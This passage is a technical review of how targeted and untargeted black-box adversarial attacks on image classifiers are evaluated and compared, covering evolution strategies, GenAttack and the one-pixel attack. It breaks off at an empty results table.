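Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three ways of choosing the target class t. For the average case, the tester draws t uniformly at random from the wrong classes. For the other two, the tester attacks toward every wrong class and reports the result for the easiest class as the attacker's best case and the result for the hardest as the attacker's worst case.

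The average-case, best-case and worst-case success rates can differ widely for the same attack. If a model has ten classes and each of the nine possible targets succeeds independently with probability 0.2, the average-case rate is 20%. At least one target succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^9, so the best-case rate is about 87%. All nine succeed with probability 0.2^9, so the worst-case rate is about one in two million.

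This calculation assumes that attempts on the same image succeed independently, which is probably wrong. Su and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes on each of 500 CIFAR-10 images. On one network, 19.82% of the attempts succeeded, and 68.71% of the images reached at least one target. Independence would have given about 86%. The actual figure is lower probably because successes are concentrated on vulnerable images. There were about 1.8 successful targets per image overall, but about 2.6 per image that reached any target. In an extreme case, if each target succeeded 40% of the time on half the images and never on the other half, the average-case rate would still be 20%, but the best-case rate would be just under 50%.

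The gap between the cases can be much wider on ImageNet because it has 999 wrong classes. If an attack toward each wrong class succeeded independently with a probability of 1%, at least one would succeed on more than 99.99% of images. The true figure would be lower for the reason just given, but an attack with a perfect untargeted score, such as EvoBA's 50 out of 50, could still have a very low success rate for a random target.

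Trying every class also takes many more queries. The 68.71% comes from nine targeted runs per image, not from an untargeted search, so it may have taken up to nine times as many queries as one run. Su and colleagues measured untargeted success both from targeted runs and from an untargeted search on the standard CIFAR-10 test images, though with different numbers of images and different settings. The two results differed by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of the three networks. With 1,000 ImageNet images, trying every class would take 999,000 runs, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 random classes per image and took the easiest and hardest of those. The easiest of 100 classes drawn from 999 is, on average, about the tenth easiest overall, so sampling makes the best case look harder than it is and the worst case look easier.

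Some testers target the least likely class, the one with the lowest probability on the original image. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, reports that such tests led to similar conclusions to its main targeted tests. The least likely class is probably harder to reach than a random one in most cases, but it may not be Carlini and Wagner's worst case, because a low starting probability doesn't determine how quickly the probability rises when the image changes. A tester can find the least likely class with one query, while finding the worst case requires running an attack for every possible target class.

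An image is usually easier to turn into a similar class. Su and colleagues could often turn a cat into a dog but hardly ever into an automobile. The difficulty can also depend on the direction, since ships became airplanes much more often than the reverse. For attacks that use one perturbation for many images, *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that turning a dog into another kind of dog is easier than turning a perfume into a padlock. Success on one hand-picked pair of classes is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

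The choice of target class t can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose that an attack on an ImageNet model succeeds 90% of the time when t is one of the ten classes closest to the original class, and 5% of the time when t is one of the other 989. A tester who draws t at random would report about 6%, while one who always takes the closest class would report 90%.

A random t also adds sampling noise, because each image gets only one draw. If the true success rate is 20%, a test on 500 images will usually land within 3.5 points of it, and a test on 100 images within 8 points. Researchers comparing two attacks can reduce this noise by giving both the same images with the same targets. Alzantot and colleagues also kept the images and targets the same when they compared GenAttack's results on an ordinary network and a defended one.

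### Targeted runs in robustness tests

Researchers who test a defence usually measure untargeted success, because they want to know whether an attacker can cause any mistake. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on a defence against score-based attacks, counts an attack as successful if it starts from a correctly classified image and changes it so that the correct class no longer has the highest score, without exceeding the perturbation bound or the query budget.

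A tester can also use targeted runs to look for untargeted mistakes. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack toward each class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both, because targeted runs toward each wrong class can find mistakes that a single untargeted run misses.

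*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) supports this advice with tests of two gradient-based attacks. The targeted version of each attack ran once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, and the untargeted version ran from five random starts. Both were measured by robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a targeted run succeeded if the model chose any wrong class, even one other than the target. The targeted version gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for one attack and in 29 of 32 for the other. Some of this advantage may come from having nine runs instead of five.

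These results help resolve a disagreement over whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues consider them much weaker. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) agrees with Kurakin and colleagues, because its average-case targeted attacks reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits by less than 3%. But forcing a classifier to choose a random target class is harder than causing any mistake, so one targeted run per image should leave more images correctly classified than one untargeted run. Carlini and Wagner were thinking of a tester who can try every class and keep the best result, so much of the disagreement comes from how many target classes each side tries.

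Without gradients, every additional target takes more queries. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tests a way to use fewer queries, in which the attack commits to one class early in the search. On 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries, this raised SimBA's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%, the same rate as when an oracle supplied the class. Square Attack's rate rose from 81% to 94%. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, didn't benefit.

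SimBA's gain is relevant to EvoBA because EvoBA also works by lowering p_y. At least in some settings, a search that targets a well-chosen class can evidently cause more mistakes than one that only lowers p_y. A class drawn at random from 999 would probably not help in the same way.

### Counting queries

Qiu and colleagues report enough detail to show how much depends on the treatment of failures. In their targeted test of the (1+1)-ES, the attack succeeded on 6.22% of images, the successful attacks used 4,220.8 queries on average, and the budget was 10,000. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean over all images is

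0.0622 × 4,220.8 + 0.9378 × 10,000 ≈ 9,640,

which matches the overall mean in the paper. In general, for a success rate s, a mean m over the successes and a budget Q, the overall mean is s·m + (1 − s)·Q. With a success rate of 6.22%, it has to lie between 9,378 and 10,000 however fast the successful attacks are. At low success rates, then, the overall mean mostly repeats the success rate in another form.

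The mean over successes has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the hard images. It also depends on the query budget. Applied to Gupta and colleagues' figures for targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 at the 1% setting, the formula gives a mean of about 2,780 queries at the 5,000 limit and 4,290 at the 10,000 limit. The mean rose because the higher limit allowed the attack to succeed on more of the difficult images, raising the success rate from 20.2% to 31.8%, and not because the attack became slower.

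Even the overall mean can be lower for the attack that fails more often. In the same test at the 10,000 limit, an evolutionary attack called IMPACT had a higher success rate than STROKE (38.4% against 31.8%) but a slightly higher overall mean (8,239 against 8,183). STROKE's mean was lower because its successes came early enough to offset its additional failures. An attacker with 10,000 queries for each image would probably still prefer IMPACT.

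If failed attacks count as using the full budget, the median over all images equals the budget whenever fewer than half the attacks succeed. The median for the (1+1)-ES in the example is therefore 10,000, from which a reader can learn only that most attacks failed. Alzantot and colleagues avoid this by taking the median over successes only. For a success rate s, that median is the point by which s/2 of all attacks had succeeded. This is almost the same as the median over all images when the success rate is 99%, but at 6.22% only about 3% of attacks had succeeded by that point, so the median describes only the easiest cases.

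Authors don't always say which of these statistics they use, but readers can sometimes infer it from the numbers. Meunier and colleagues report a mean of 9,789 queries for a targeted attack that succeeded on 83.2% of images with a budget of 100,000. If they had counted each failure as 100,000 queries, the failures alone would have added 16,800 to the mean. The reported mean must therefore include only successes. Counting failures at the full budget would raise it to about 24,900.

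Query counts would be harder to interpret for a targeted version of EvoBA, because the L0 limit can end a run after roughly 5,000 of the 10,000 queries. Suppose the attack succeeded on 20% of images, after 3,000 queries on average. The overall mean would be 4,600 if each failure counts as the 5,000 queries it used, and 8,600 if it counts as the full 10,000. Anyone who tests the conversion should report which limit ended the failed runs.

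A curve of success rate against query budget avoids most of these problems. Each point gives the share of images on which the attack had succeeded by that number of queries, so a reader can pick the budget of interest. The overall mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line, from zero up to the budget. *GRAPE* (2026), which tests a search method partly on adversarial attacks, recommends such curves because time or the price of an API may limit an attacker's queries in practice. If an attack plans its steps around the budget, for example by shrinking its changes on a fixed schedule, the first 10,000 queries of a long run may do worse than a run designed for 10,000.

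### Perturbation size and confidence

Many attacks have a fixed perturbation bound and are measured by how often they succeed within it. Others look for the smallest perturbation that works, so their success rate means little unless the perturbation size is limited. With label-only access, for example, a targeted attack often starts from a photograph of class t and moves it gradually toward the original image while the model keeps predicting t. The image is already classified as t at the start, and the attack improves by reducing its distance from the original. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) therefore compares attacks by the L2 distance they have reached after a given number of queries.

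The median perturbation size is also undefined when most attacks fail. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots this median against the number of queries, for targeted and untargeted attacks, and omits the line wherever fewer than half the attacks succeeded.

Papers also report distances in different units, so their limits can't always be compared directly. An L-infinity bound of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner measure L0 in pixels, so EvoBA's limit of 1,000 colour values would be about 333 in their units.

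Some papers also report target confidence, the probability p_t that the model gives to the target class after a successful attack. Su and colleagues average it over the successes only. Target confidence depends heavily on the stopping rule, since an attack that stops as soon as t becomes the top class will usually end with a lower p_t than one that continues until p_t passes 50%. Aiming for higher confidence can also lower the success rate and increase the perturbation. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports both effects for a larger κ, the setting that makes an attack continue until t leads by a wider margin, but the resulting images generally fooled other models more often.

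### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the protocols of four targeted-attack studies from 2018 to 2021 and that of Gupta and colleagues. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Study | Images | Choice of t | Bound | Query budget | Query statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 1,000 random ImageNet images (100 for label-only access) | Random | L-infinity 0.05 | A high cap, e.g. 1,000,000 with score access | Median |
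| Alzantot and colleagues | 1,000 MNIST, 1,000 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet images, all correctly classified | Random | L-infinity 0.3 (MNIST) or 0.05 | 100,000 (1,000,000 for ImageNet) | Median over successes |
| Meunier and colleagues | 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images | Uniformly random among the wrong classes | L-infinity 0.05 | 100,000 | Mean over successes, median, success curve |
| Qiu and colleagues | ImageNet, number not stated | Not stated | L-infinity, value not stated for the main targeted results | 10,000 | Mean over all images, mean over successes, median over all images |
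| Gupta and colleagues | 500 ImageNet images | Uniformly random among the wrong classes | 1% or 2% of pixels (nominal) | 5,000 and 10,000 | Mean over all images |

Researchers still chose one random target class per image in 2026, as they did in 2018, but their query budgets are now much smaller. Ilyas and colleagues set a high cap so that they could see the whole distribution of the number of queries. A success rate with a budget of 1,000,000 queries can't be compared directly with one at 10,000, even if the rest of the protocol is the same.

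Qiu and colleagues don't say how they chose the target class t, so their targeted success rates could be for random classes or easier ones. They set the L-infinity bound to 0.05 in their main untargeted experiments but don't state one for the main targeted results. These gaps make their results harder to compare with those of other studies, but a reader can still compare their three strategies with one another, as long as all three had the same images, targets and bound.

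A single table can also mix protocols. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compares its attack, which had at most 3,500 queries, with attacks that had 10,000, but allows its own attack a slightly larger L-infinity change. The smaller budget hurts the new attack and the looser bound helps it, so the net effect is unclear. In Alzantot and colleagues' ImageNet results, ZOO's median is about 2.6 million queries, so GenAttack's limit of 1,000,000 didn't apply to ZOO. They also matched the two attacks on L-infinity distance, although ZOO is designed to keep the L2 distance small.

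*SoK* (2023), a review of black-box evaluations, finds that papers also differ in their assumptions about what the attacker sees and what other data or models the attacker has. In one case, using substitute models to strengthen a baseline overturned the original paper's claim.

Small differences between query counts from separate papers mean little, because even rerunning an attack can change its average. Gupta and colleagues list an average of 1,044 queries in their main table for IMPACT's untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 at the 2% setting, and 1,408 for a patch version of Sparse-RS. When they ran the attacks again with the same hardware, batching and way of counting queries, the averages were 839 and 1,557.

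Comparing targeted and untargeted success rates requires checking what else differed between the experiments. Meunier and colleagues used 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries for their untargeted attacks, but 1,000 images and 100,000 queries for their targeted ones. The larger targeted budget makes the gap between the two success rates look smaller than it would at equal budgets. Their success curves allow a fairer comparison because they show the targeted rate at 10,000 queries. Gupta and colleagues kept the same limits for both goals but used rectangles 24 pixels long in untargeted attacks and 6 pixels long in targeted ones, so the difference between their success rates isn't due to the goal alone. Qiu and colleagues used a budget of 10,000 queries in all their experiments. If their bound was also the same for both goals, their results come closest to showing the effect of changing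 only the goal, although the unknown choice of t still limits how far they apply.

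## Experiments that run one strategy toward both goals

If a targeted attack needs only a new fitness function, a strategy that succeeds at untargeted attacks should still succeed when its fitness function rewards one chosen class. Researchers have tested this with several evolution strategies. Some were slower but succeeded almost as often, while others went from fooling the classifier on most images to fooling it on almost none.

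### Three strategies on one network

Qiu and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted attacks on ImageNet with the (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES. Each strategy evolved the enlarged pattern of 32 × 32 colour blocks described earlier. The L-infinity bound was 0.05, presumably for both goals, and the budget was 10,000 queries. The fitness was −log p_y for untargeted attacks and log p_t for targeted ones, and each run stopped at its first success. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, the only network they attacked with both goals. Each failure counts as 10,000 queries in the medians.

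| Strategy | Untargeted success | Median queries | Mean over successes | Targeted success | Median queries | Mean over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 70.68% | 17 | 88.5 | 6.22% | 10,000 | 4,220.8 |
| NES | 89.83% | 19 | 532.9 | 4.24% | 10,000 | 2,960.4 |
| CMA-ES | 99.87% | 21 | 281.2 | 77.09% | 4,876 | 4,142.3 |

In the targeted test, CMA-ES still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images, but its median number of queries rose from 21 to 4,876. The other two strategies failed on nearly every image. NES had beaten the (1+1)-ES by 19 percentage points in the untargeted test but did slightly worse than it in the targeted one.

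They suggest that CMA-ES may have done better because it evaluates 25 candidates per generation, while they set up the other two to evaluate only one. Their experiment can't confirm this, because CMA-ES also learns which directions to sample in.

A population of one severely handicaps NES, because each slope estimate then depends on a single random direction, weighted by its fitness. Every sample pulls the search toward itself in an untargeted attack, where the fitness −log p_y is never negative, and pushes it away in a targeted attack, where the fitness log p_t is never positive. Good samples pull only a little harder, or push only a little less, than bad ones, so the search makes progress only over many steps.

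The two fitness functions also differ in size. If p_y is 0.9, the untargeted fitness is about 0.1, and if p_t is 0.00001, the targeted fitness is about −11.5. With the same learning rate, the targeted search would start with steps about 110 times as long. Ranking or standardising the fitness values usually corrects this, but neither works with a single sample. Qiu and colleagues don't describe their version of NES in detail, so it may have corrected for this in some other way. If it didn't, the new fitness function also changed the step length, and a different learning rate might have given a much better result.

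### Success by chance

Untargeted attacks at this bound often succeed before the search has adapted. CMA-ES updates its distribution only after a full generation of 25 candidates, but its untargeted median on ResNet-50 was 21 queries, so random samples from the initial distribution were enough for at least half of the images. On VGG-16, another standard network, the median was three queries for all three strategies. The highest untargeted median at this bound was 71, for NES on Inception-v3. Qiu and colleagues remark that random noise is sufficient at bounds of 0.05 and above.

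The search starts in a way that makes such luck more likely. It draws the initial values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and clips the perturbation to between −0.05 and 0.05. About 96% of the values fall outside that range, so the first candidate adds or subtracts the full 0.05 in almost every block.

Meunier and colleagues had already found that such noise is surprisingly effective. They divided each image into equal square tiles and randomly added +ε or −ε to each whole tile, where ε is the perturbation bound. With ε at 0.05, a single random pattern often changed the prediction. The most effective number of tiles was the same for all three networks and all noise levels they tried. Inception-v3 resisted the noise better than ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and they suggest that its mixture of filter sizes may weaken the effect. They also note that their evolution strategies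 behave much like random search in the first queries, which partly explains the low query counts.

Random search alone succeeded on about 38% of images on Inception-v3. Half of those successes took no more than five or six queries, but the search failed on the other 62% of images even after 10,000 queries. Almost any noise evidently works on some images and almost none works on others, so drawing more random patterns soon stops helping.

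The random baseline of Ilie and colleagues, which changes scattered pixels instead of tiles, levelled off similarly. On CIFAR-10, it had a higher success rate than EvoBA at budgets below 112 queries but gained little after that.

Qiu and colleagues' (1+1)-ES also had most of its untargeted successes early. These successes took 88.5 queries on average, so at most 9% of them can have taken more than 1,000. The remaining 9,000 queries therefore added little, raising the success rate by at most about 6 percentage points. The strategy's targeted success rate was about 6%.

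Random noise succeeds much less often in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one, because the errors it causes rarely produce the target class. If these errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet, one in 999 would be the target class. The errors for a given image are probably concentrated on a few classes, which would make most target classes even less likely.

Qiu and colleagues' untargeted results at a smaller bound support this explanation. With a bound of 0.01 on ResNet-50, random noise was usually too weak to change the prediction. The median for CMA-ES rose to 1,276 queries, and its success rate fell to 83.53%, not far above its targeted rate of 77.09%. The success rate fell to 22.13% for the (1+1)-ES and 35.70% for NES, so much of their earlier untargeted success depended on a bound at which random noise works well. Both still succeeded several times more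 often than in the targeted test, so the chosen class made the task harder in other ways too. As in the lynx and toaster example, t may start far below the top class, and the search then needs many small gains in the same direction. The comparison is imperfect because a smaller bound also limits what a good search can achieve.

Clipping may have caused a further problem for the (1+1)-ES. If the strategy stores the unclipped values and clips only the copy it sends to the model, most stored values lie well outside the bound. Small mutations then leave almost all of the clipped image unchanged, and the one-fifth rule shrinks the mutations after repeated failures. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, warn that enforcing a bound this way creates flat regions where many inputs have the same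 loss.

They measured the effect in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 using diagonal CMA-ES, which adapts a separate step size for each variable but ignores correlations between variables. With clipping, the attack failed on 0.5% of images and needed an average of 984 queries when it succeeded. When a smooth function kept the perturbation within the bound instead, the attack never failed and needed an average of 840 queries. The effect was small for diagonal CMA-ES, but nobody seems to have measured it for the (1+1)-ES.

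### Why the fastest strategies fell furthest

Meunier and colleagues also used tiles in full searches, in which the strategy evolves the noise for each tile instead of drawing it once. They attacked Inception-v3 with a bound of 0.05. The table shows their results with 50 tiles, which probably means 50 along each side, or 7,500 variables for a colour image.

| Strategy | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
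|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 100% | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 191 | 94.0% | 3,797 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 63 | 83.2% | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, discretised | 97.4% | 38 | 64.2% | 4,619 |

The Cauchy (1+1)-ES draws its mutations from a distribution that occasionally produces very large steps. The discretised strategy allows only +ε or −ε for each value and learns how likely each should be. CMA-ES needed 630 queries on average for untargeted attacks and 6,662 for targeted ones. Targeted attacks had a budget of 100,000 queries and untargeted ones only 10,000, so the gap in success rates would be larger at equal budgets than the table shows.

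The four strategies' ranking by median speed in untargeted attacks is the reverse of their ranking by targeted success. The discretised search was the quickest at causing any error, because it tries only the extreme values where random noise works best. But it was the least successful of the four at reaching a chosen class, failing on more than a third of the images.

Meunier and colleagues expected something like this. They argue that targeted attacks need more precision, which favours strategies such as diagonal CMA-ES that adapt a step size for each coordinate. They think untargeted attacks favour fast random exploration, as in the (1+1)-ES. They add that full CMA-ES, which also learns combinations of coordinates, may run slowly but makes the best use of a fixed number of queries when precision matters.

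They offer this reasoning as a hypothesis and don't test it separately. Their results fit it, since the two continuous versions of CMA-ES had the highest targeted success rates. But CMA-ES also differs from the (1+1)-ES in its population, its averaging over good candidates and its rule for the overall step size, and any of these could explain the higher rates. The discretised search also adapts a step for each coordinate and still did worst, so adapting these steps is not sufficient. A direct test would run CMA-ES with its directions fixed, then with one step size per coordinate, then with full adaptation, and keep everything else the same.

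When Meunier and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy in untargeted attacks with the difference between the highest probability of any wrong class and p_y, no success rate in the comparison changed by more than two percentage points. The average number of queries for the Cauchy (1+1)-ES with 50 tiles fell from 510 to 347. Success rates were so close to 100% that they had little room to improve, but the choice between these two untargeted formulas clearly mattered much less than the choice of goal.

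The two studies report similar results for CMA-ES. Its median for targeted attacks was 4,692 queries in Meunier and colleagues' study and 4,876 in Qiu and colleagues', although the networks and populations of images differed. The results for the (1+1)-ES were very different. Meunier and colleagues' Cauchy version succeeded on 83.2% of images with a median of 6,049 queries, so even if that median covers only the successes, it had succeeded on at least 41% of images by then. Qiu and colleagues' version had succeeded on only 6% after 10,000 queries, so Meunier and colleagues' larger query budget can't explain the difference. The Cauchy mutations, the handling of the bound, the number of tiles and the choice of target classes could all have contributed. The 6% success rate therefore can't be taken as representative of simple strategies in general.

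### NES with fifty samples

Roith and colleagues, in a paper revised in September 2026, provide a more favourable test of NES. They used 50 samples per generation and the projected gradient method of Ilyas and colleagues, with reduced-resolution perturbations and a bound of 0.05. They compared NES with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), in which a group of candidates drifts toward a weighted average of their positions. Better candidates get more weight in the average, and candidates farther from the average receive more random noise.

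The paper reports using exactly the same settings for targeted attacks on ImageNet as for untargeted ones. However, the loss changed from a margin to a cross-entropy, and the budget was 100,000 queries, compared with apparently 10,000 for untargeted attacks. The table gives the failure rate and the median number of queries over successful runs.

| Network | NES untargeted | NES targeted | CBO untargeted | CBO targeted |
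|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.6%; 1,072 | 1.7%; 7,651 | 1.5%; 120 | 3.5%; 7,800 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2%; 715 | 0.8%; 5,305 | 0.1%; 70 | 0.9%; 3,730 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1%; 154 | 0.1%; 4,234 | 0.01%; 10 | 0.2%; 2,239 |

On ResNet-50, NES kept a success rate above 99% without retuning when the attack became targeted, though its average number of queries rose from 1,044 to 5,931. This is the best support in these studies for the idea that changing the fitness function is enough. The targeted median was 5,305 queries, so NES succeeded on at least roughly half of the images within the 10,000-query budget that gave Qiu and colleagues a 4.24% success rate. The difference must come mainly from how the two groups set up the attack. Roith and colleagues note that their untargeted results also differ from those of Qiu and colleagues, and say they can't identify the cause.

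They conclude that CBO is strong in easy settings but the worst of their methods for targeted attacks on ImageNet. The table clearly supports this only for Inception-v3, where CBO failed about twice as often as NES and averaged 14,478 queries per successful attack, compared with 10,164 for NES. On VGG-16, CBO failed slightly more often but needed fewer queries. On all three networks, though, CBO's large speed advantage shrank or disappeared in targeted attacks.

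How many more queries a targeted attack needs than an untargeted one depends heavily on how quickly the untargeted attack succeeds. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries rose about sevenfold for NES and 53-fold for CBO, yet CBO had the lower targeted median. NES samples so close to the current image that its first 50 queries are nearly copies of the original, so it can't succeed by chance as early as a search that starts with strong noise. The targeted medians of NES, CBO and the two versions of CMA-ES with continuous values are between about 2,200 and 7,800 queries, while their untargeted medians range from 10 to 1,072.

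A population larger than one clearly helps NES, but a larger population isn't always better. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, compared populations of 25 and 100 in targeted attacks. They targeted the class that the model ranked second on the original image, which is usually easy to reach, and let each run continue until it succeeded, so they compared perturbation sizes instead of success rates. On handwritten digits, the larger population reduced the average L2 distance for an evolution strategy developed at OpenAI from 1.95 to 1.66, but raised it for CMA-ES from 1.46 to 1.83. On CIFAR-10, which has more variables, it reduced the distance for CMA-ES from 3.43 to 2.83. They ran no untargeted attacks, so their results don't measure the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks.

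### One pattern for every image

Attacking many images at once took far more than changing the fitness function. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) used CMA-ES to find a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model when added to almost any image. They queried each image only once to avoid detection. CMA-ES evolves a small tile, which the attack repeats across the whole image, whereas each of the tiles used by Meunier and colleagues covers one part of the image.

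For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the fitness was the cross-entropy for the correct class. For targeted attacks it was the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class, or of the strongest rival if the attacker doesn't know the correct class. Willmott and colleagues chose the other settings by searching over a grid for each experiment, and nearly all of them changed:

| Setting | Untargeted | Targeted |
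|---|---|---|
| Tile | 3 × 3 × 3 (27 variables) | 20 × 20 × 3 (1,200 variables) |
| Population | 150 | 500 |
| Images per candidate | 1 | 20 |
| Initial step size | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total queries | 40,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Success on ResNet-50 | 67.45% | 20.57% |

The targeted attack succeeded less than a third as often as the untargeted attack, even with a thousand times as many queries. It was tested on only one target class, the ocarina, because it took so long to run. The two tests also used somewhat different images, since the untargeted test included only images the model classified correctly, while the targeted test included all images the model didn't already assign to the target class.

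On smaller images, the success of the targeted attack depended heavily on the choice of class. The untargeted attack fooled the model on 74.1% of CIFAR-10 images, while the targeted success rate averaged 28.3% over the ten classes. It was 71.17% for birds but 2.57% for airplanes. On handwritten digits, the untargeted attack succeeded on 83.6% of images, but the targeted version found no effective pattern.

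The changes to the code may still be minimal, since a programmer would replace the fitness function and a few numbers and leave CMA-ES itself the same. But Willmott and colleagues describe several of the changes as necessary. They found that small tiles generally failed in targeted attacks, probably because a pattern with so few variables can't produce a particular class in many different images. A larger tile gives the strategy more variables to optimise, which takes more queries. Evaluating each candidate on 20 images instead of one makes its fitness depend less on which images are used.

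They don't report the targeted success rate with the original settings, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. A universal attack is also much harder than an attack on one image, so an attacker who converts EvoBA to targeted attacks wouldn't need 40 million queries. The attacker might well have to change the generation size, the pixel batch size or the L0 limit along with the fitness function, though.

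### How far the results apply to EvoBA

A search of preprints found no targeted run of EvoBA, although someone may have published one elsewhere. The same search found only one test from 2025 or 2026 that ran an evolution strategy toward both goals, the study by Roith and colleagues. Its networks were no newer than those of the earlier studies. VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 all date from 2014 or 2015. Meunier and colleagues showed the weakness to tiled noise only in convolutional networks of that generation, so the gap between the goals could be larger or smaller on current image classifiers.

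EvoBA also differs from all of these attacks in recolouring a few pixels completely instead of changing nearly every pixel slightly. Its untargeted attacks on ImageNet took a median of 728.5 queries, or about 49 generations, so it relies less on a lucky first pattern than the attacks of Qiu and colleagues do. However, like the (1+1)-ES, whose results range from 6% to 83%, it follows a single parent and does not learn which directions work.

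In targeted attacks, the more successful strategies mostly used a median of about 3,700 to 7,800 queries. This adds to the concern about EvoBA's L0 limit, which ends a run after roughly 5,000 queries.

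## Attacks designed for a chosen class

Researchers who design an attack for a chosen class can build the whole search around that class. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, has only a targeted version. Its fitness function is the log-odds of the target class t, and nearly every other part of its search also differs from EvoBA's.

### How GenAttack works

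GenAttack takes the original image, the target class t and an L-infinity bound δ, and keeps a population of six images:

1. It makes the first six images by adding random noise between −δ and δ to every value of the original.
2. It queries the attacked model on each image and uses the log-odds of t as the image's fitness.
3. It finds the fittest image, the elite. If the model assigns the elite to t, the attack returns that image and stops.
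4. Otherwise, it copies the elite unchanged into the next generation. EvoBA has no such step.
5. For each of the five other places, it draws two parents, with softmax chances that favour the fitter images. The child takes each of its values from one parent or the other.
6. It adds fresh noise to a random share of the child's values (5% on small images), then pulls back any value that is now more than δ away from the original. The search returns to step 2 with the new generation.

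The last step keeps every image within the bound. EvoBA uses up some of its L0 limit in every generation, while GenAttack can keep revising the same values until it runs out of queries.

Step 3 tests only the elite, which can delay success. Suppose one image has a p_t of 0.40 and the model assigns it to t, while another has a p_t of 0.42 but a probability of 0.45 for a rival class. The second image is the elite, so GenAttack doesn't test the first. This couldn't happen with the margin as the fitness function, because the margin is positive only for images that the model assigns to t. EvoBA avoids the problem by testing every child.

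Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack with randomly chosen target classes. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 handwritten digits with a median of 996 queries, and on 96.5% of the CIFAR-10 images with a median of 804. On ImageNet, it succeeded on all 100 images against Inception-v3, with a median of 11,081. At six queries per generation, these medians correspond to 166, 134 and about 1,850 generations. ZOO, the leading black-box attack at the time, needed a median of more than two million queries on each of the three sets and succeeded on only 18% of the ImageNet images.

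### What made GenAttack fast

The ImageNet result depends heavily on two additions to the search. First, GenAttack evolves a noise pattern 96 pixels wide and enlarges it to cover the image, which cuts the number of variables from 268,203 to 27,648 if the pattern is square and in colour. Second, it adapts the mutations. At first, each mutation changes about half of the values by up to 0.4δ. Whenever 100 generations pass without a fitter elite, the share of values changed and the maximum change both shrink by a tenth, down to minimums of 10% and 0.15δ.

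Without these additions, GenAttack still succeeded on all 100 images, but its median rose to 97,493 queries, nearly nine times as many. Because the fitness function stayed the same, the increase came from the change to the search. Alzantot and colleagues removed both additions together, so the test doesn't show which one saved more queries.

They also compared population sizes on 20 images. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries, and six was a reasonable compromise. Qiu and colleagues suggested that CMA-ES might succeed at targeted attacks because it has 25 candidates per generation. GenAttack's results suggest that a much smaller population can be enough, at least in a search that also keeps its best image.

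Alzantot and colleagues give no figures to support their preference for the log-odds over p_t. Both formulas rank images in the same order, so GenAttack would pick the same elite from any given population with either one. Only the choice of parents and the crossover could differ, mostly because of the logarithm.

The extra term for the other classes begins to matter only when the attack is close to success. With a softmax temperature of 1, an image with a p_t of 0.4 is 1.33 times as likely to become a parent as one with a p_t of 0.3 if the fitness is log p_t, and 1.56 times as likely if the fitness is the log-odds. When the two values of p_t are 0.004 and 0.003, both ratios are about 1.33. A proper test would run GenAttack with p_t, log p_t and the log-odds, and tune the temperature separately for each. Otherwise, a formula could do badly only because the temperature didn't suit it.

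Targeting a chosen class doesn't seem to require a purpose-built genetic algorithm. Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack, which is such an algorithm, needed 25% fewer queries than the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, whose median was 14,737. CMA-ES, a general-purpose strategy, needed a median of only 4,692 in Meunier and colleagues' targeted test. All three attacks faced the same network architecture with the same bound, but the two studies used different images, so the exact ratio between their results means little. GenAttack and this version of CMA-ES both searched for a coarse pattern instead of adjusting every pixel separately, which may matter more than the type of algorithm.

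### Success with very few pixels

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues has a much smaller search space, since each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Differential evolution starts with 400 candidates and creates a new one for each in every generation. It compares each new candidate only with its own parent, which keeps the population varied. Each search lasts at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the attack needed between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average.

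Su and colleagues first ran the targeted attacks on a version of CIFAR-10 from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. This version includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies of images. They calculated its untargeted success rates from the targeted searches alone. The table compares these rates with those for the standard CIFAR-10 images, on which they also ran a separate untargeted search.

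| Network | Kaggle, targeted | Kaggle, any of nine targets | Standard, targeted | Standard, any of nine targets | Standard, separate untargeted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
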